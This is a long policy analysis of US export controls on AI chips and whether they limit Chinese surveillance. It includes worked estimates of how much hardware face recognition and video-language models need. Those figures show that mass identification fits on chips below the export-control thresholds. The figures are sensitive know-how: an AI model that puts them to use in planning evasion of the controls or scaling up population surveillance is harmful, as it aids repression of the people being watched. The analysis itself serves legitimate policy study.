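# Do export controls on frontier AI chips limit surveillance and repression?

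## What the chip controls restrict, and why they were expected to limit repression

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it later extended that requirement to dozens of other countries. Legal restrictions on selling or renting out such chips are called frontier compute controls. The American controls set the terms for everyone else because nearly every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or machinery.

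The controls are mainly meant to slow the Chinese military's use of AI in weapons, planning and intelligence. But from the beginning, US officials also gave a human-rights reason for them, citing the Chinese government's use of AI to watch its own citizens. Some policy analysts expected the controls to make that surveillance harder. Whether they do depends on details that are mostly missing from the public debate, such as what the law counts as a powerful chip and how much computing a surveillance system needs.

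### AI chips, training and inference

An AI model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with an input such as a photograph or a sentence. Nearly all the computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, an operation called a multiply-accumulate, which is repeated billions of times. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Many AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia and its rivals built for video games, where drawing a scene takes the same sort of arithmetic. This still complicates regulation, since a good gaming card is also a fair AI chip.

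Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters. It runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time, mostly before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the trained model on new data, such as a camera frame or a message.

Keeping the best chips out of a country hurts training a lot, and hurts inference by an amount that depends on the model. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work on one calculation and keep exchanging results, so a slow chip or connection delays all the rest. Inference on camera images is easy to split among modest chips because each frame is a separate small job. But a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters may not fit in a modest chip's memory. A police force that buys a finished face-recognition system does only inference, because the vendor has already trained the model.

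### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives technical descriptions of controlled items and the reasons for controlling them. AI chips are in entry 3A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. Officials review licence applications under a policy set by the regulations: a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the 2022 rule by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presumption of denial as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban.

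A chip that scores below the limits in the entry is a sub-threshold chip, and BIS cannot require a licence for its sale to China on the basis of its rating. BIS can still restrict exports through the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence whatever the chip's rating, and through end-use controls, which restrict exports because of what the buyer will use the item for.

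BIS relied on those two for years. CSIS gives the standard example of why it stopped. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university got the processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also removes barriers between its commercial firms and its armed forces, so a seller often can't tell which kind of buyer it is dealing with. In 2022 the US government stopped trying to separate the two and applied the controls to the whole country. The same reasoning applies fairly well to police work, since a shopping centre and a police bureau can order the same video server from the same distributor.

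### The reasons BIS gave in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave its reasons in the preamble to the rule of 7 October, and most of them concern weapons. It wrote that the Chinese government was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said the government was also using them to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In one sentence on surveillance, the Bureau wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools, which rely on processing huge amounts of data efficiently, "without regard for basic human rights to monitor, track, and surveil citizens". It then listed surveillance among the uses it meant to restrict, alongside nuclear weapons development and intelligence analysis.

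Human rights were also part of the policy for deciding license applications. The Bureau presumed denial because buyers might use the chips against US national security or foreign policy interests, which it said included "promoting the observance of human rights throughout the world."

Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler made a similar argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that China was using its supercomputing and AI capabilities to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens, and fuel its military modernization". CSIS's *Export Controls and Human Rights* dates the first American export controls on human-rights grounds to the 1970s, after a public outcry in 1974 over a US company that was considering selling voice-recognition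 technology to the Soviet Union.

Surveillance was therefore a real reason for the controls, but BIS gave little support for it. In the preamble's sentence on surveillance, BIS names no system, police agency or chip, and does not state how much computing the tools require. The legal category also suggests that surveillance was not the main concern. BIS put the AI chips under "regional stability", a heading it also uses for military goods, rather than "crime control", the Commerce Control List heading for equipment such as fingerprint and voice-print analysers.

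### How the rules rate a chip

The current definitions are in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 follows an industry habit of counting one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Most AI chips run faster on smaller, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from raising or lowering a chip's score by picking a different size. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with number size, the highest score counts.

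The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ (chip area in square millimetres)

The area used to calculate density includes only processing silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, not the memory stacked beside the processor. Density is a rough measure of how advanced the chip is, because newer designs and factories fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre.

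Entry 3A090 combines the two measures in four tests, and a data-centre chip that meets any of them is a controlled chip.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips in the .b rows are weaker, and BIS allows a lighter notification procedure for many of them. Paragraph 3A090.c covers the fast memory that AI chips need.

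The rules do not restrict any chip with a TPP under 1,600, whatever its density. They also exempt chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 and a density below 3.2, and those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density below 1.6. These gaps are deliberate. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that checked more than 100 chips against the rules, BIS wanted to catch weaker data-centre chips that a buyer could use in large numbers to train big models. Lowering the TPP limit alone would have also restricted discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government was not trying to control.

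A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as a gaming card, falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b unless its TPP reaches 4,800. At or above that level, the lighter procedure applies. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090, the top gaming card of its generation. Under the 2023 rules, an exporter needed an expedited licence to send one to China but no licence to send one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam.

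### Four chips, rated

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to rate most of its products. The T4, for example, is a small data-centre card from 2018 that Nvidia sold for inference. Its peak speed is 130 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 65 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 65 × 8 = 1,040. The chip measures about 545 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 1.9.

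Nvidia advertises about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, a data-centre chip from 2024. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that many of the numbers in the calculation are zero and the chip skips them. The regulations use the rate for dense operations, where the chip skips nothing, so the figure has to be halved to 1,979 trillion. TPP is then 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia's figure of 242 trillion operations for the RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card from 2023, has to be halved for the same reason.

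| Chip | Market | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | data centre | 130 | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 | sub-threshold |
| RTX 4060 | gaming | 121 | 968 | 159 | 6.1 | sub-threshold |
| A100 | data centre | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | data centre | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020 and trained many of the large models of the following years, exceeds the 4,800 TPP threshold by only four per cent. The RTX 4060 has a slightly higher performance density than the A100 but is far from being controlled, because density triggers a licence requirement only for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

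Fifteen T4s match one H200 in rated performance, but the rating doesn't limit how many T4s a customer may order. CSET points out that a manufacturer can't split a controlled chip into pieces on a single circuit board, since BIS adds up everything on the board. The same doesn't apply to separate cards in one server, because the entry for computers, 4A090, covers machines that contain a controlled chip. Fifteen T4s would be a poor substitute for an H200 in training a large model, but they might be enough to read number plates from a few hundred cameras.

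The number of chips does matter under one part of the controls. The 2022 rule added an end-use control on electronic items, including lower-rated chips, that are bound for a "supercomputer" in China. The regulations define this as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. At Nvidia's published peak speeds, reaching the 32-bit threshold takes roughly 10,000 A100s or 25,000 T4s.

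### How the rules changed

The first version of the controls, in 2022, applied only to chips that met thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their connection to other chips. CSIS gives these thresholds as 300 trillion operations per second and 600 gigabytes per second. The connection threshold was meant to single out chips that engineers network together in data centres, and it left game consoles unrestricted. It was also easy to design around, and Nvidia legally sold versions of its chips with slower connections, made for the Chinese market.

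The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that these chips could train models nearly as well as the originals. In October 2023 it rewrote the entry into its present paragraphs .a and .b and dropped the connection test (BIS, 2023). According to CSET, it also extended the controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and added a rule for companies with headquarters in China that buy through foreign subsidiaries. By this point the official purpose seems wholly military. In its summary of the 2023 rules, BIS refers to technologies that China could use to modernise its forces. CSET says the rules target chips for training frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, because of how those models might be used for weapons.

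Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit just inside one of the gaps in the rule. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 on the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H200, which gives it a density of 2.9. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed one. In July the government said that it would grant the licences, and in August the Trump administration set their price at 15 per cent of the revenue. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change during this period.

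The largest loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for direct exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave the H200 as an example. The H200 falls below the TPP ceiling because TPP counts dense operations; using Nvidia's sparse figure, it would score over 31,000. The H200 has more than three times the TPP of the A100, which the original rule had banned in practice.

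Case-by-case review comes with conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer and that, for a given product, the computing power it ships to China is at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end user, a weapons programme or an organisation on the Entity List.

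Another rule, in November 2026, dealt with remote access to chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists no changes to the thresholds.

### Human rights in the 2026 text

The January 2026 rule does not contain the terms "human rights" or "surveillance". BIS justified the change as necessary to keep America's technological lead, and the rule's conditions protect American supply and guard against military use.

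As of June 2026, the paragraph on AI chips in eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the standing regulations that governs these licences, did not mention human rights either. The omission stands out because the same section still requires officials to weigh human rights when somebody applies to export firearms, or to send certain minor military and satellite parts to China.

The regulations have also included a general clause, in a neighbouring section on crime control, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications for items that need a licence for some other reason if the buyer could use them specifically to violate human rights. The ban on military end users also covers a country's national police, because the regulations include them in the definition of "military end user". That should exclude some of the buyers most relevant to repression. It is less clear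 how the ban applies to a city police bureau, or to a private contractor who runs the bureau's servers.

The rules no longer indicate that repression shapes decisions about AI chips in particular. In 2022, human rights were among the stated grounds for refusing an application to export A100s, but in 2026 an official reviewing an application for H200s would find those grounds only in a different section.

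### The argument that the controls limit repression

The surveillance sentence of 2022 reflects a broader idea, that controlling computing hardware is a good way to govern AI. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues stated this idea most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that hardware has four properties that data and algorithms lack. Large collections of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Access is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas anyone can copy a file. Chips are quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical limit. And very few companies can make the best chips, so governments need to put pressure on only a few.

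The general argument holds best for the largest computing projects. It is hard to detect a room with a dozen gaming cards or to stop someone from acquiring them, and Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments leave small-scale computing alone. Whether the argument covers surveillance therefore depends on whether surveillance is a large-scale use of computing, which they don't settle.

In November 2022, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published a commentary that made the connection outright. *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) said the controls would curb human-rights violations in China by "cutting off key inputs necessary to maintain its surveillance state", an effect it described as less discussed than the military ones. According to the commentary, advanced chips power the AI systems and supercomputers that the Chinese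 government uses to track minorities and dissidents around the country, by processing personal data from phone trackers, biometric markers, and shopping and travel records. A companion piece by CNAS (2022) made a similar point about the Dutch company ASML, whose machines Chinese factories use to make chips for state surveillance systems, among other things.

As a claim about cause and effect, this rests on three premises:

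1. Repression depends on capabilities that need controlled chips.
2. The controls keep those chips from the police who would use them.
3. Nothing else serves the police as well.

If all three are true, the controls limit repression. If one is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however true the other two may be.

The CNAS commentary discusses the dependence of repression on chips in the most detail, but it relies on the word "advanced", which also covers chips that aren't controlled. A T4, for example, is advanced by any ordinary standard, with billions of transistors and a design that only a handful of factories in the world could have made, yet it falls far below the export-control threshold. Chinese police could therefore be using advanced chips without using controlled ones, and the commentary gives no figures on what any surveillance system runs on. Its claim might still be right.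 A job that is small for one camera adds up over a whole country's cameras, and a system that joined everybody's records together might need far more computing power than one that matches faces.

Whether the controls keep the chips from the police depends on enforcement and on what the rules cover. The controls fail to do so if police can rent controlled chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, keep using the stock they bought before 2022, or obtain a licence under the January 2026 policy. The premise about substitutes fails if Chinese-made chips, a larger number of sub-threshold chips, or simpler software with more officers would give the police roughly the same results. This premise is separate from the first because a task might need a chip of the A100's class, and the police might still lose nothing if a Chinese company makes one.

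A better version of the argument than the one CNAS published focuses on the companies that supply the police. Police may need only small chips to run a face-recognition model, but controlled chips matter for training it. If the controls slow these vendors, the police get worse products later, even if they never use controlled chips themselves. This requires that the vendors' models be large enough for the hardware limit to matter and that the vendors have no good model to start from. Open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, weaken the argument because anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt them without paying for the original training.

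One defence of the controls does not depend on these premises. The crime-control section gives two purposes for restricting exports on human-rights grounds: to deter abuses and to "distance the United States" from them. A government can refuse to supply a police state because it does not want to take part, even if the police then buy the same thing elsewhere. Kendler's remark in 2022 that American technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation" fits this reasoning. This is a respectable reason for the controls, but it doesn't show whether they reduce surveillance of anyone in China.

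### The steps of repression

"Surveillance" covers several activities that use very different amounts of computing. They can be separated into five steps: collect, recognise, combine, decide and coerce. For example, a government that wants to punish people who attended a banned religious meeting might collect data about the meeting, recognise people in that data, combine it with other records, decide whom to punish, and then coerce them.

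A government that monitors people first collects data. Cameras film the streets, phone companies log which handsets are nearby, and ticket offices record who travels to a city on a given day. This takes sensors, cables and storage, but very little AI.

Recognition turns the raw recording into database entries. A model finds each face in the video and converts it into a face template, a short list of numbers that software can compare with the templates on file. Other models read number plates or transcribe speech. Surveillance systems use AI chips mainly at this step.

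The police then use data fusion to link records from separate sources, such as face images, phone data and train tickets, to one person. Some data fusion uses modern AI, and some matches identity-card numbers between tables, which ordinary database software has done for decades. The CNAS commentary, which discusses phone trackers and travel records, is mainly about this step.

The authorities then decide whom to single out. They may use an officer with a list, a fixed rule (anyone who attended the meeting *and* has a relative abroad), or a model that produces a risk score. The last step is coercion, such as a police visit, a refused passport or a prison sentence, which requires police officers, courts and cells.

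Chip controls can directly affect only the steps in surveillance and repression where computing is scarce. They may also reduce repression indirectly, because a police force that recognises fewer people has fewer to detain. But if a state already identifies far more suspects than its officers can visit, a somewhat slower recognition system may not change what happens to anyone.

### What it means for a control to bind

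A control binds on a harm if, without the control, the harm would be larger, come sooner or cost less to carry out. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so the trend in surveillance since 2022 doesn't show by itself whether the controls worked. A rise might have been steeper without them, and a fall might have happened anyway.

Export controls can constrain surveillance in different ways, and people who argue about the controls often have different ones in mind. Suppose a city wants face recognition on 10,000 cameras. The controls could deny it the system entirely or delay the system by two years. They could raise the cost, perhaps because the city needs more cards and electricity or buys from a smuggler. They could also lower the quality, so that the system arrives on time and on budget but misses more faces or mistakes more people for someone else.

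The phrase "cutting off key inputs" suggests denial, the most demanding of the four claims. The others are more plausible but would do less to limit repression, and how much less depends on the case. A two-year delay in getting a working system might matter greatly to people who use the time to leave the country. Added cost matters to a poor district but hardly at all to a ministry that treats the project as a priority.

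If the controls lower the quality of surveillance, repression doesn't always decrease. A matching system that misses more of its targets lets some of them escape notice, but if it also returns more false matches and the police act on them without much checking, the controls shift harm onto other people. Where the purpose is intimidation, accuracy may hardly matter, because residents who believe the cameras recognise them change their behaviour.

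A control can also constrain a company without limiting surveillance or repression. Chinese AI developers would almost certainly have bought more A100s and H200s if the law had let them. That shows the controls constrain Chinese AI development, which was their main purpose. Showing that the controls also kept police from tracking someone would require tracing the hardware through a vendor and a police contract to one of the five steps.

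The evidence for each kind of binding is also in a different place. Added cost should appear in contract prices, delay in tender dates, and lower quality in test results, if those are published. Denial is the hardest to find, because a police bureau that gives up on a project before inviting bids leaves no document. Procurement records will therefore tend to understate the controls' effect. The size of the error depends on how often police wanted to do something that required a controlled chip, which can be estimated from the computing needs of the tasks.

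## How much computing face and video recognition needs

Face recognition is the surveillance task whose computing needs are easiest to measure, because researchers publish the size of their models and an American government laboratory times commercial software. It needs far less computing than the controlled chips provide. Newer models that answer plain-language questions about video need much more, so the controls may matter for them.

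### From a camera frame to a name

Face recognition software first uses a detection model to find each face in the frame, then crops and rotates the face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A recognition model converts the crop into a face template, usually a list of 512 numbers. The developer trains this model to produce nearly the same list for two photographs of one person and different lists for photographs of two people. To compare two templates, the program multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. A high total means that the two faces probably belong to the same person.

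A passport gate makes one comparison, between the traveller's face and the passport photo. Police trying to identify an unknown face have to compare it with every template on file, so the computing needed grows with the size of the file.

These steps can run in different places. A full-HD camera produces roughly 500,000 bytes of compressed video per second, while a template takes 512 bytes if the program stores each number in one byte. Finding the faces inside the camera and sending only the crops or templates therefore saves a lot of network capacity. A server in a police station or shopping centre can make templates for nearby cameras and check them against a watchlist. Only a search through a whole population's photographs needs a data centre, mainly because the file is so big.

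Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebFace260M*, timed complete systems with this division in mind, allowing 100 milliseconds for systems meant for phones, 500 for local surveillance servers and 1,000 for the cloud. All of them ran on one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630 v4, a ten-core server processor from 2016, with no AI chip. ResNet-100, a common recognition model, needs 12.1 billion multiply-accumulates per face, and with a good detector the whole pipeline took 481 milliseconds. With ResNet-200, which needs about twice as much computation, it took 892. The light models that fit into 100 milliseconds were much less accurate. At a setting where one in 100,000 pairs of strangers passes as a match, the best of them missed 12.4 per cent of true matches, compared with 3.0 per cent for ResNet-100.

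A police force short of computing would get worse recognition only if the shortage were severe. The computing time behind those two results differs only between a tenth of a second and half a second on one processor core. ResNet-100's 12.1 billion multiply-accumulates are about 24 billion operations, so a T4, a chip below the export-control threshold with a peak of 130 trillion operations per second, could in theory make more than 5,000 face templates a second. Software rarely gets near a chip's peak speed, but at a fifth of it a T4 would still make about 1,000.

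### The cost of training

A simple formula gives the approximate cost of training a model like this:

training operations = operations per image × 3 × number of images × passes through the data

The factor of 3 comes from how training works. Each image is run forward through the model, then a backward step finds how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward step.

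Zhu and colleagues trained on 42,474,558 web photographs of about two million people and went through them 20 times. Their best model was ResNet-200, at 23.9 billion multiply-accumulates per image, or about 48 billion operations:

48 billion × 3 × 42.5 million × 20 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The figure for ResNet-100 is half that. The ResNet-200 system ranked third among 430 entries in the US government's test, so the larger figure is for a model that was close to the best in the world at the time.

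The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training the face model took about 1/80,000 as many operations as the European threshold and 1/800,000 as many as the Californian one. That estimate leaves out the computing used to clean the training data. The researchers had downloaded 260 million images, many of them of the wrong person. They trained a model, used it to remove the wrong images, trained a better one on the rest, and went through the images three times in all. Including this work brings the total to roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Even a hundred failed projects of that size would together use less than 1/300 of the European threshold.

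Those laws are based on the number of operations behind a model, but the export controls are based on chip performance, so a small total doesn't prove that a vendor can manage without controlled chips. Training times are better evidence. One machine with eight GPUs trained ResNet-100 in 233 hours, just under ten days, and 32 such machines did it in nine hours. The paper doesn't name the GPU, but the researchers used version 10.0 of Nvidia's CUDA software, which predates the A100 and doesn't support it. Nvidia's best data-centre chip before the A100 was the V100, which has a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5. Those figures put it in one of the gaps in entry 3A090. *FastFace* (2024) later described a training schedule that processed the same 42 million images on a single GPU in about six days, with accuracy only a third of a percentage point lower than with a standard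 method.

Memory can become a problem when the training set contains very many people, because the usual method stores a separate row of numbers for each person. In tests for *GIF* (2025), that method ran out of memory at eight million people on eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each. A vendor training on a national identity-photo file would quickly pass that number. But the paper's own method went from one million to 64 million people with almost no extra memory, so better software removes most of this obstacle.

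Photographs seem to matter more than hardware for face recognition. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same model, ResNet-100, on all of their data instead of a tenth of it, missed matches fell from 10.4 to 3.0 per cent. The larger models they compared differed much less from one another. A government that holds identity photographs of its whole population already has the scarce input, which no American export rule covers.

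### Searching 1.4 billion faces

China has about 1.4 billion people. Comparing one face with a template for each of them takes 1.4 billion × 512, or about 717 billion, multiply-accumulates, which is 1.4 trillion operations. A T4 running at peak speed would do that arithmetic in a hundredth of a second.

Storing the file is harder. How hard depends on how the program stores each template:

| Storage | Bytes per template | Whole file (GB) | T4s to hold it | H200s to hold it |
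|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 numbers of 32 bits | 2,048 | 2,870 | about 180 | 21 |
| 512 numbers of 8 bits | 512 | 717 | 45 | 6 |
| compressed code | 64 | 90 | 6 | 1 |

Reading the file also takes longer than doing the arithmetic. A T4 reads its memory at up to 320 gigabytes per second, so it needs a twentieth of a second to read all 16 gigabytes. The arithmetic on those templates takes about a two-hundredth of that time. The H200 has 15 times the TPP, but a single search would not be much faster, at about 0.03 seconds, because the chip also has to read through its much larger memory. TPP is a poor measure of how well a chip does this job because it counts only arithmetic.

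The compressed code in the last row is made by splitting the 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and replacing each group with the number of the nearest entry in a table of 256 typical groups. The templates for the whole country then fit into the memory of one ordinary server. An index reduces how much of the file each search reads. The program sorts the templates in advance into, for example, 40,000 clusters of similar faces and searches only the 400 nearest, or one per cent of the file. Both methods miss some true matches. For example, a bad photograph may land in the wrong cluster. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that one version of Dermalog's software searched much faster than another but was much less accurate.

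Vendors' own results suggest that searching large databases doesn't require special hardware. ROC (2025), an American company, says its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on "modest hardware resources", though it doesn't name the processor. If search time grew in proportion to the number of records, the same machine could search 1.4 billion in just under three minutes, and a hundred such machines sharing the work could do it in less than two seconds.

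A government that wanted to identify everybody all the time would need much more computing. If its cameras captured ten billion faces a day, about seven per resident, searching the full file for each one would take 1.4 × 10²² operations a day. At this volume, the program can compare hundreds of faces with a stored template each time it reads that template, so arithmetic becomes the limit. At a fifth of peak speed, the job would keep about 6,400 T4s or 420 H200s busy. With the one-per-cent index, the arithmetic would need about 64 T4s. Making the ten billion templates would take another 110 or so, and several times that at rush hour. All this is well within reach of a national police force that can't buy controlled chips.

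### What NIST's tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of face recognition. Companies submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the companies have never had access to. In 2019 NIST stopped accepting algorithms that need a GPU in its one-to-one test (NIST, 2019). *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) allows a median of 1.5 seconds to make a template from a 640 × 480 image and a tenth of a millisecond to compare two templates, each on one processor core. The template limit was one second until 2020, so NIST has made some room for heavier models, but the scores still come from software that runs on an ordinary processor.

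Those scores are very good when the photographs are good. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of October 2026, covers 451 developers. On police mugshots, the best rival software missed 0.20 per cent of true matches and the median developer's missed 0.44 per cent, when set to accept one in 100,000 false pairs. Most street cameras take worse pictures than unattended border kiosks, where people look down or stand half out of the frame. On the kiosk pictures, the best rival software missed 3.3 per cent of true matches and the median developer's missed 13.2 per cent.

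Searching a large file adds another difficulty. In the 2021 report, the best software found the right person among 12 million in all but about 0.1 per cent of searches when the photos were good and an officer reviewed the candidates. When the software had to decide alone, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 searches for people not on file, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5 per cent and all the others missed more than 8 per cent. One of the two came from SenseTime, a Chinese company that the US had put on the Entity List in 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, SenseTime and CloudWalk, another Chinese company on the list, were still leading several categories in early 2023. Accuracy has kept improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, reported that its newest entry came first in the 12-million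 search and made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching border photos to visa photos.

False matches limit mass identification more than computing does. Grother and colleagues calculate that one false alarm per 400 searches of their file of 12 million corresponds to about one false match in five billion comparisons. At that rate, roughly three in ten searches of a file of 1.4 billion would produce a false match, so ten billion searches a day would produce about three billion. Police could set a stricter threshold, but then they would miss more of the people they are looking for. Faster chips wouldn't help much, because NIST attributes most of the remaining errors to ageing, injury, poor images, twins and lookalikes.

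### Cameras per card, and the chips inside the cameras

A server has to decode video before recognition can start. Nvidia advertises that a T4 can decode up to 38 full-HD streams at once. That is the vendor's maximum for decoding alone, but the recognition work is about as large. If the software examines five frames a second and finds five faces in each, 38 streams produce 950 faces a second, close to the 1,000 templates estimated above. Detection adds to this, but software can remove much of the work by following a face from frame to frame and keeping only a few templates for each "face track", as ROC (2019) calls it. On these assumptions, a city with 10,000 cameras would need about 260 T4s if it sent all its video to central servers.

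Smaller installations may need no AI card. CyberLink's *One Face Recognition API Platform. Complete Data Control* lists a four-core Xeon E3 or an equally old AMD processor as the minimum for a recognition workstation. The GPU is optional, and the suggested one, Nvidia's RTX A2000, has a TPP of about 500. ROC (2020) claimed that most of its competitors needed two to three times as much processor hardware for the same video. This is a marketing claim, but it gives an idea of how much hardware a buyer can save by choosing more efficient software.

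A camera that makes its own templates needs even less computing. RegNet-800MF, one of the light models that Zhu and colleagues tested, takes about 1.7 billion operations per face. Processing fifty faces a second would use less than a tenth of the capacity of a chip that does one trillion 8-bit operations per second. Such a chip has a TPP of 8, and the lowest threshold in the rules is 1,600.

Old factories can make chips of this kind. In 2018 the Chinese designer Rockchip released the RK3399Pro, a general-purpose chip made on a 28-nanometre process, with an AI unit rated at between two and three trillion operations per second. American restrictions on equipment for making processors start at the newer 16- and 14-nanometre generations, which are harder to make. Camera makers rarely disclose which chip a product contains, according to IPVM's *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips*,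 so it is hard to tell which process a given camera depends on. But a source in the camera supply chain described the camera chips as "relatively easy to manufacture compared to smartphone processors" in TechNode's *Huawei's HiSilicon unit begins shipping in-house surveillance camera chips* (2023).

American controls clearly hurt one company in the same market. Huawei's chip-design unit, HiSilicon, had about 60 per cent of the world market for surveillance-camera chips in 2018 and less than 4 per cent by 2021, after the US restricted sales to Huawei, according to a broker's estimate in SiliconANGLE (2023). Other chipmakers took over the rest of the market, so camera makers could go on buying chips. By September 2023, HiSilicon was shipping camera chips made in China, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Huawei unit ships Chinese-made surveillance chips in fresh comeback sign*.

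### Models that answer questions about video

Face recognition can only find people, and older video software can only find the objects or events that its developer trained it on. A video-language model takes video frames and a written question and answers in words. An officer could type "tell me when somebody unfurls a banner" without a developer having to train a banner detector. Of all kinds of video surveillance, this one seems the most likely to need controlled chips.

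Researchers in 2025 used data-center AI chips for video models. *StreamingVLM* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a model built to follow endless video, kept up with eight frames per second on one H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. *video-SALMONN S* (2025) needed about ten seconds and 24 gigabytes of memory to answer a question about an hour of video, sampled once a second. It ran on an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The experiments for *AViLA* (2025) used two A100s.

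By late 2026 a T4 could run much of this. In *You Only Look Multiple Times*, Ben Abbes, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models on one T4 card. Each model wrote a short description of the last 16 seconds of video, and a separate language model then answered multiple-choice questions from the descriptions alone. Without any description, the language model got 29.4 per cent right.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory on the T4 (GB) | Seconds per description | Correct answers |
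|---|---|---|---|---|
| YoloMT | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, 4-bit, faster software | 2.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | does not fit | – | 52.3% |

The researchers built YoloMT themselves and trained it to write this sort of description, so the test suits it. The Qwen models are general-purpose, and their parameters are public. The 4-billion-parameter model, which a T4 can run, did almost as well as the 8-billion one, which is slightly too big for the card. At 16-bit precision, the 8-billion model takes up 17.5 gigabytes, and the T4 has 16. Storing its parameters in fewer bits would probably make it fit without lowering its score much, since the 2-billion model lost less than a point when the researchers cut it to 4 bits. It would probably also fit on a gaming card such as Nvidia's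 RTX 3090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of about 2,300, far below the 4,800 threshold for gaming chips.

The number of cameras is a bigger problem. A T4 that writes one description per second serves about one camera, so the city with 10,000 cameras would need about 10,000 T4s, compared with 260 for face recognition. About 660 H200s would do the same work if both cards ran at the same fraction of their rated speed. The controls would raise the cost, perhaps enough that a city would give up on watching every camera this way. They wouldn't stop police from using such a model on a few hundred cameras, or on recordings after an event. The test also used coarse video, at 256 × 256 pixels, which is enough to describe a man carrying a box but seldom enough to recognise his face across a street.

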